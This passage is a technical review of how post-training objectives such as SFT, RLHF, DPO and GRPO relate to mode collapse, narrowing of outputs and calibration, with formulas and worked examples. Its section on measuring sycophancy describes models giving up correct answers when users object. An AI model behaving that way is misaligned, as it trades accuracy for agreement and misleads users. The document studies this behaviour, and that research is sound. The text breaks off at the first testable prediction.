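# Whether the type of post-training objective predicts mode collapse, sycophancy and narrower outputs in language models

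## How are models trained after pretraining, and how are the side effects measured?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, a phase called post-training. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from comparisons between a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is updated according to the score each one receives.

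Post-training makes models far more useful, but researchers have blamed it for several side effects. Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers than the models they started from. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, nearly every answer to a prompt is the same. A model's confidence can stop matching how often it is right, and some models give up a correct answer as soon as a user objects. Published work often attributes such an effect to one training method. Testing that claim requires stating exactly what each method optimises and measuring each behaviour.

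### Output distributions and sampling

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The vocabulary of the LLaMA models has about 32,000 tokens, according to Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the token after that. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

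$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with those parameters.

The output distribution for a prompt is the set of all possible answers with their probabilities. It is far too large to write out, so researchers sample from it by running the same prompt many times. Suppose one model, asked to name a fruit, gives "apple" a probability of 0.6, "pear" 0.3 and "fig" 0.1, while another gives "apple" 0.98. Ten samples from the first model will contain about six apples, while ten from the second will all be apples roughly four times in five. With only one sample from each, both answers would probably be "apple" and the difference would not show.

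Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens a model's output probabilities without any training, so comparisons between models have to use the same temperature. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled every model at 0.6, even though the recommended setting for the base model was 1.0.

### What each method optimises

Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make the text in the training corpus more probable, and the result is the base model. SFT keeps the same loss and changes the text. The loss, which *OpenRLHF* (2024) writes out for the classic pipeline, is

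$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y$ is now an example answer written by a person or by another model (a teacher model). A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30. The formula has no term for bad answers. They lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgments instead of examples. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt. The researchers split the rankings into pairs and fitted a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that gives each answer a score. Its loss is

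$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers it is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. The contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, so the reward model learns from fairly noisy labels.

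The language model then trains against this score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The prompts $x$ come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the model writes the answers itself. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT checkpoint (the model saved at the end of SFT). The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. Its value depends on the order of the two models. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty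 keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers.

Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), removes the reward model. The best possible solution to the objective above has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when training has made answer $y$ more probable and negative when it has made it rarer. With $\beta h_\theta$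 in place of the reward, the reward model's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two values of $h_\theta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer drops to half its old probability and the rejected one to an eighth. DPO can therefore reach a lower loss while making both answers less likely, which SFT on the preferred answer cannot do.

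Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the method under that name for tasks such as mathematics, where software can compare the final answer with the right one. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$. The checker gives answer $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm converts this into an advantage, the answer's standing within its group:

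$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If two answers out of eight are right, each of them has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, the figures become +0.58 and −1.73. A rare success thus gets a stronger push than a common one. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, there is no difference to learn from. The model then maximises

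$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote the answer. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so the model gains nothing by pushing a token further than that in one update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the idea simply: GRPO compares several answers to a single question.

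Training setups labelled GRPO can differ in both the KL penalty and the source of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight at 0.04, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps the term in its objective, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out. *DeepSeekMath* also used a trained reward model to score outputs, so GRPO does not always involve a checking program. To interpret a claim that GRPO causes some behaviour, one needs to know the reward and whether there was a KL penalty.

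### Objective, data and stage

Developers normally run these methods one after another. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO on a mix drawn from about 354,000 preference pairs, and finally RLVR. They released a checkpoint for each stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer open pipeline with the same order. Much of the evidence on what each stage does comes from these two model families because outsiders can download every checkpoint.

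Comparing the checkpoints before and after DPO does not isolate the effect of the DPO objective, because the difference also depends on the training data and the starting checkpoint.

The data can differ a great deal under nearly the same objective. In Tülu 3, a GPT model judged answers drawn from a pool of models. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, every preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The starting point also differs. Olmo 3 has a "Think" line, which reasons at length before answering, and an "Instruct" line, which answers directly. Karouzos and colleagues point out that SFT for Instruct begins from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the Instruct figures show the effect of SFT on a model that has already been through it once. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, although the late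 part of that model's pretraining included instruction data and written-out reasoning.

Isolating the effect of the objective requires keeping the data and the starting checkpoint the same. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They trained copies of one Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint with several preference objectives on the same pairs, and another copy with SFT on the preferred answers alone. The comparison is still imperfect because SFT doesn't use the rejected answers, so that copy learns from half the text.

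The source of the answers also matters. In SFT, the answers come from a fixed dataset. In RLHF and RLVR, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the training data change as the model does, and an answer it never produces can't be rewarded. DPO falls in between, with answer pairs that are usually fixed in advance but may come from the model's own SFT checkpoint (as the original method assumes), other models (as in Olmo 3), or both (as in Tülu 3).

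| Objective | Who writes the training answers | What supplies the signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or teacher models, in advance | The example itself |
| RLHF | The model, throughout training | A reward model fitted to human preferences |
| DPO | The SFT checkpoint or other models, usually in advance | The choice between two answers |
| RLVR | The model, throughout training | A checking program |

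Whether a model trains on fresh samples can be varied separately from the objective. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers when they were sampled from the starting checkpoint and when they were sampled from the current model. Sampling from the current model gave clearly better results later in training.

### Measuring variety

Distributional narrowing is any reduction in the spread of a model's answers, and mode collapse is its extreme. Measures of spread fall into two families, one for wording and one for meaning, and they can disagree completely. Take eight invented answers to the question of what to do on a rainy afternoon:

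1. Visit a museum.
2. Go to the museum.
3. Try your local museum.
4. How about a museum?
5. Museum trip, definitely.
6. I'd spend it in a museum.
7. The museum is perfect for rain.
8. Why not see some museum exhibits?

An n-gram measure counts distinct runs of $n$ words or tokens. These eight answers contain 36 words, 26 of them distinct, and 28 two-word sequences, 25 of them distinct. They therefore score as varied, although all eight give the same advice. Longer answers also contain more distinct sequences by chance alone. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by using expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, which divide the count by the number expected from random draws.

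To compare meaning, researchers run each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance of a set is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. If the museum answers all had the same vector, the distance would be 0, though with a real embedding model it would be slightly higher. Suppose four of the eight answers suggested baking bread instead, and the two ideas had a cosine similarity of 0. Then 16 of the 28 pairs would contain one answer of each kind, and the distance would rise to 16/28, or 0.57.

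The Vendi score expresses the same information as an effective number of distinct answers. One arranges the similarities between all $K$ answers in a square table, divides every entry by $K$, and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one and act roughly like the shares of separate groups. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 for eight identical answers and 8 for eight unrelated ones. Four answers about museums and four about bread score 2, while seven about museums and one about bread score 1.46. The Vendi score and the embedding distance are normally computed from the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge.

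These figures describe variety among answers to the same prompt, which researchers compute for each prompt and then average. To measure variety across prompts, they take one answer to each of many prompts and measure how much those answers differ. A model could repeat the same answer whenever it gets a particular question but answer each question differently, and it would score zero within prompts but high across them. If a model opens every story with a lighthouse, whatever the request, that repetition across prompts may not show up in within-prompt figures.

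None of these measures takes quality into account, and random tokens are extremely diverse. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore count distinct valid answers as a share of all answers. Karouzos and colleagues instead measure the spread among correct answers only. The two methods can rank models differently. Suppose model A writes eight programs, of which only two run, and those two do different things. Model B's eight programs all run, but they form four pairs of programs with identical behavior. B scores higher on the first measure, by 4/8 to 2/8. Among working programs alone, A looks more varied because no two of its programs match.

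Token entropy is computed directly from the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often don't have. At one position in the text it equals $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 give 0.17. A sharp fall in token entropy during reinforcement learning is called entropy collapse. Token entropy tracks wording as much as meaning, so a model choosing freely among the eight museum sentences could have fairly high token entropy.

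For problems with a right answer, the usual measure of range is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@4 is 0.73 and pass@8 is 0.96. Large values of $k$ separate models with the same pass@1. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@8 of nearly 1, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 0.5.

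### Measuring confidence and sycophancy

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence may be a figure the model states in words or one that researchers compute from its token probabilities, and the two need not agree. The most common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

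$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five it is 90% confident and gets three right, a gap of 0.30. On three it is 70% confident and gets two right, a gap of 0.033. On the last two it is 50% confident and gets one right, so there is no gap. The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.16.

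A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgment. Flattery is hard to score, so much of the work measures only how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Blank and colleagues chose 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 wordings of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 wordings.

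Using only questions that every model initially gets right keeps differences in knowledge out of the comparison. It probably also favors easy questions, on which models would be expected to hold firm, so the sycophancy rate on harder questions could well be higher. The rate also includes cases where the model would have changed its answer after a neutral "are you sure?", so distinguishing deference from instability requires a control conversation in which the user asks again without taking a side.

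## What does each objective predict in theory?

In theory, each objective has a target, which is the output distribution that would score best on it. Successful training on an objective with a narrow target produces a narrow model. If the trained model is narrow even though the target is broad, the cause is how optimisation proceeded. A few lines of algebra give the exact target for SFT and for reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

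### SFT and forward KL

Write $p$ for the distribution of example answers to a prompt. Averaged over those answers, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence. The divergence reaches zero when the model gives every answer the same probability as the data does. SFT therefore trains the model to match the data distribution, whether that distribution is narrow or wide. If 60% of the example answers recommend a museum and 40% recommend baking, the best model recommends them in the same proportions. If the examples come from a teacher model that always recommends the museum, the best model always recommends it too.

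A KL divergence that averages over the target's answers, like this one, is a forward KL. The reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p)$, averages over the model's own answers. Suppose the target is the 60/40 mix and the model only ever recommends the museum. The forward KL is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to an answer that the target includes. The reverse KL is only $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51, because its average includes only the museum, which has a probability of 0.6 under the target. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of probable answers.

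Forward KL covers the mass in the training data, not everything the model could do before, so it can remove variety that the base model had. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a model that has one old behavior and learns a new one from examples of the new one alone. If the two behaviors don't overlap, keeping a share $w$ of the model's probability on the old one raises the loss by $\log\frac{1}{1-w}$. A share of 0.3 adds 0.36, and the loss is lowest when the share is zero. Adding old examples to the data fixes this. If they make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the mix, the loss is lowest when the model keeps exactly that share of its probability on the old behavior.

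Many datasets also contain only one answer per prompt, so the literal target is to give that answer with probability one. A model falls short of this extreme only because it shares its parameters across prompts and training stops early. Many passes over a small dataset could therefore narrow a model even if the dataset as a whole is varied.

### The tilted optimum

The reward and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective are both averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one term:

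$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the optimum behind DPO. Since the constant $Z$ doesn't depend on the model, the best score comes when $\pi = \pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this short proof and calls $\pi^*$ the tilted distribution, because the reward tilts the reference towards high-scoring answers. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

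The last expression also shows why people call reinforcement learning a reverse-KL method. The model minimises a divergence from itself to the target, averaged over its own answers. This holds only when training includes the KL penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* states this condition, and many RLVR runs don't meet it.

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four answers. The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy, so it equals four when four answers are equally likely.

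| | A | B | C | D | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 with β = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 3.1 |
| Rewards 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0 with β = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.7 |

Training with pass/fail rewards nearly eliminates D and changes little else. Lowering $\beta$ further removes the rest of D's probability, leaving A, B and C at 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, or 2.9 effective answers. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, meaning the reference with its wrong answers removed. With graded rewards, B and C together end up with about 15% of the probability, even though they are nearly as good as A, and a smaller $\beta$ would leave them with almost none.

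Deleting wrong answers can increase variety. If a reference model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and three right answers 0.1 each, deleting the wrong answer raises the effective number of answers from 2.6 to 3.

### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with the settings people normally use, the target itself is narrow. Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, $y$ and $y'$, under the tilted distribution:

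$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = e^{[r(y) - r(y')]/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about $10^{43}$ times likelier than the other. If the rewards are equal, the answers' probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one.

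When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which answer the trained model prefers. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with two good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1.0 but a lower probability under the reference. The formula predicts that the preferred answer switches at $\beta = 0.132$, and the models they trained at 0.15 and 0.10 did prefer different answers.

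*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because it keeps every answer's probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never be sampled in practice.

Reversing the penalty changes the target less than one might expect. If the penalty is $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the optimum becomes

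$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the graded rewards in the table this gives 0.79, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.01, or 2.0 effective answers instead of 1.7. The direction matters more when $\beta$ is very small. At $\beta = 0.01$, B and C together keep about 2% under the forward penalty and less than three parts in a billion under the reverse one. Either way, nearly every answer is A.

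The paper's title goes further than the algebra in one respect. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, when right answers earn equal rewards, the target is still narrow if the reference model already heavily favored one of them. But training toward that target loses no variety among right answers. The target narrows the choice among them only when their rewards differ.

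In their own experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. The optimum would keep the base model's ratio between the two. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually the one the base model favored. Something other than the target must have caused these runs to settle on a single number.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of rarer good answers just enough to cancel the reference model's preference. It picks a common good answer $z$ as an anchor and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward $r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. In the pass/fail example, B would get a reward of 1.14 and C 1.35, and all three right answers would have a target probability of about 0.33. On the integer task, MARA runs kept producing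 both numbers. On open-ended chat prompts, the results were mixed. The base and GRPO models each averaged 4.0 functionally distinct answers, and the best MARA version averaged 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. Semantic diversity, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.22 in the base model to 0.19 under both GRPO and MARA.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

A simpler and more common explanation is that reinforcement learning causes mode collapse because it minimises reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, call reverse KL the root cause. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also faults standard RLVR for relying on it, and Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, treat the contrast between mode-covering SFT and mode-seeking reinforcement learning as background knowledge.

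Mode-seeking, however, depends on the model being unable to match the target. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates the exact reverse KL for a model that can reproduce only one part of a mixture. The result is $-\log$ of that part's weight, so the model minimizes it by picking the heaviest part, with no added penalty for missing the others. With the 60/40 mix, reverse KL is 0.51 for museums and 0.92 for baking. But if the model can produce any mixture of the two, both forward and reverse KL are lowest at exactly 60/40. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that language models are flexible enough to do this, which leaves the shape of the target as the main question.

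Dymetman thinks they usually aren't. In his example, two imperfect models try to match a target with three valid answers. One is right 93% of the time and spreads its answers almost exactly as the filtered model does. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. As $\beta$ shrinks, accuracy outweighs everything else in the objective, and when $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the narrow model scores higher. A weak penalty therefore favors a narrow model if the network can't be both fully accurate and broad, even though the target is broad.

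Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that holds the target fixed and changes only the divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They take the filtered model as an explicit target and approximate it using a family of divergences that ranges from mode-seeking to mass-covering. On a theorem-proving benchmark, varying the divergence let them control the trade-off between precision and diversity. The direction of the divergence therefore matters in practice, which counts against the view that only the target matters.

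The evidence from Li and colleagues is weaker. They add a term to GRPO that makes the model's relative preferences within each group of answers match the answers' rewards. With this term, solutions to hard combinatorial problems scored 43.9% on a quality measure, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. But the term also changes the target, and they use a mean squared error loss rather than a forward KL. Conversely, *SAGE* (2026) keeps the reverse KL but reshapes the reference distribution, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k.

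Training a model on its own samples can cause collapse under either forward or reverse KL. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021), a physics paper, trained a generative model on its own samples, reweighted to imitate forward KL, and the model still collapsed onto one mode. Reweighting samples can't restore a kind of answer that the model has stopped producing.

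GRPO creates a further difficulty for the reverse-KL explanation. Its usual implementation adds an estimate of the reverse KL to the loss, but Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the resulting gradient is biased. At a single position in the text, the average gradient works out to

$$-\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is the gradient of the forward KL from the reference to the model. Many GRPO runs have therefore used something close to a forward penalty without intending to, and a loss of variety in those runs can't be put down to a reverse-KL penalty.

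### Collapse among equally good answers

Without a KL penalty, any distribution over right answers maximizes the expected pass/fail reward. A model that always gives the same right answer and a model that spreads its probability over a hundred right answers both have an expected reward of 1. Which distribution the model ends up with therefore depends on the path training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out that path for a simple model with one adjustable score per answer. Under steady gradient ascent on expected reward, two answers $i$ and $j$ drift apart at the rate

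$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the current average reward. The probabilities appear as multipliers because the model samples a common answer more often and so reinforces it more often. In the four-answer example with pass/fail rewards, the average reward is 0.9 and each right answer has an advantage of 0.1. The products are 0.04 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.02 for C, so A pulls ahead although it is no better. By the time D has fallen to 1%, A has reached about 0.53, B 0.30 and C 0.16. The filtered model would have had 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22.

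Sinha and colleagues call complete collapse inevitable, even when rewards are equal, but their equation supports a weaker claim. Two right answers with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ drift apart at a rate equal to the probability of a wrong answer times $(p_i - p_j)$. The drift therefore slows as the model improves, and it is zero if every answer scores the same. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio of the two probabilities back toward its value in the reference model.

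Chance also matters in actual training, because right answers that happen to appear in a batch gain probability at the expense of right answers that don't. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective corrects this. A small penalty corrects it only weakly, which may be why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the less likely number.

The number of ways to reach an answer also affects which answer a model settles on. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training but eventually went to the first almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness. In text, an answer that can be phrased in many ways could have a similar advantage.

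Their proposed fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. A common answer still gets more updates, but each update is proportionally smaller. The model then settles where

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

For the graded rewards in the table, the resulting probabilities are 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 and 0, which gives 3.0 effective answers instead of 1.7. In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the group of sampled answers, and sets a lower limit on that estimate so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards.

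Sinha and colleagues tested it with Gemma-3 4B on three kinds of puzzle for which they could list every valid solution. The share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. On causal graphs, the share ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the lower limit. The method also requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same outcome, which is easy for a graph and much harder for an essay.

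### Preference collapse and DPO

Preference data usually contain disagreement, and the tilted optimum can erase it. If two answers are one point apart in score, 73% of labellers should prefer the higher-scoring one. If the reference model gives both the same probability, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained model produces them in a ratio of $e$ to 1, or 73% to 27%, which matches the labellers. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $e^{10}$ to 1, and the answer that 27% of labellers preferred appears about once in 22,000 samples.

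*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and treats it as the extreme case of a bias that KL regularisation introduces. A non-uniform reference model causes the bias even at $\beta = 1$, because its probabilities multiply those implied by the labellers' preferences. The paper's alternative, preference matching, uses a different regularisation term so that the model's probabilities match the preferences. In the example, rewarding entropy instead of closeness to a reference model produces this match, since maximising $\mathbb{E}[r] + H(\pi)$ gives probabilities proportional to $e^r$.

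DPO targets the same tilted distribution if the preference data are plentiful and reflect real proportions. But most datasets contain only one judgment per pair, which DPO treats as a 100% preference. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grows, so no value of $\beta$ stops the gap at a finite size. Only early stopping and conflicting examples keep the rejected answer's probability above zero.

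The DPO loss also allows the preferred answer to become less likely, and shared parameters can make this happen. An update would raise the preferred answer and lower the rejected one if the model could adjust each separately, but answers share words and style, so changing one affects others. For example, a model might have three equally likely replies, with no joke, one joke and two jokes, and a single parameter that controls how likely jokes are. If a labeller prefers one joke to two, training makes jokes less likely, which widens the gap between those two replies as intended. The three probabilities might become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The preferred reply has then fallen from 0.33 to 0.24, and the most likely reply is the one with no joke, which was not part of the labeller's comparison.

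### SFT on selected answers

Much SFT data consists of model outputs that someone has filtered for quality, and training on these comes very close to reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = P(\text{right}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid y \text{ is right}\right]$$

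Apart from the factor $P(\text{right})$, this is the SFT update on the model's own correct answers. The first step of filtered SFT therefore points in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step. Later steps differ because the SFT dataset stays fixed, while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples.

They also share a target, the filtered model. SFT on correct samples from the reference model trains toward it, and KL-penalised pass/fail training approaches it as $\beta$ goes to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret older methods such as STaR and RAFT, which fine-tune on high-reward samples, as forward-KL training toward a similar target.

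SFT on the best of several sampled answers can give nearly the same result as the penalised optimum. Suppose someone samples four answers per prompt from the reference model in the table, keeps the one with the highest graded reward and trains on it with SFT. A is kept whenever at least one of the four samples is A, which happens 87% of the time. B and C are kept 8% and 5% of the time. The penalised optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ was 86%, 9% and 6%. A second round, sampling from the newly trained model, would raise A to more than 99.9%, and a developer could still accurately describe the whole process as supervised fine-tuning alone.

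### Testable predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments can check:

1. The variety of an SFT model should follow its data. Two copies of one checkpoint, trained on the same prompts with varied and with uniform answers, should differ clearly in spread.
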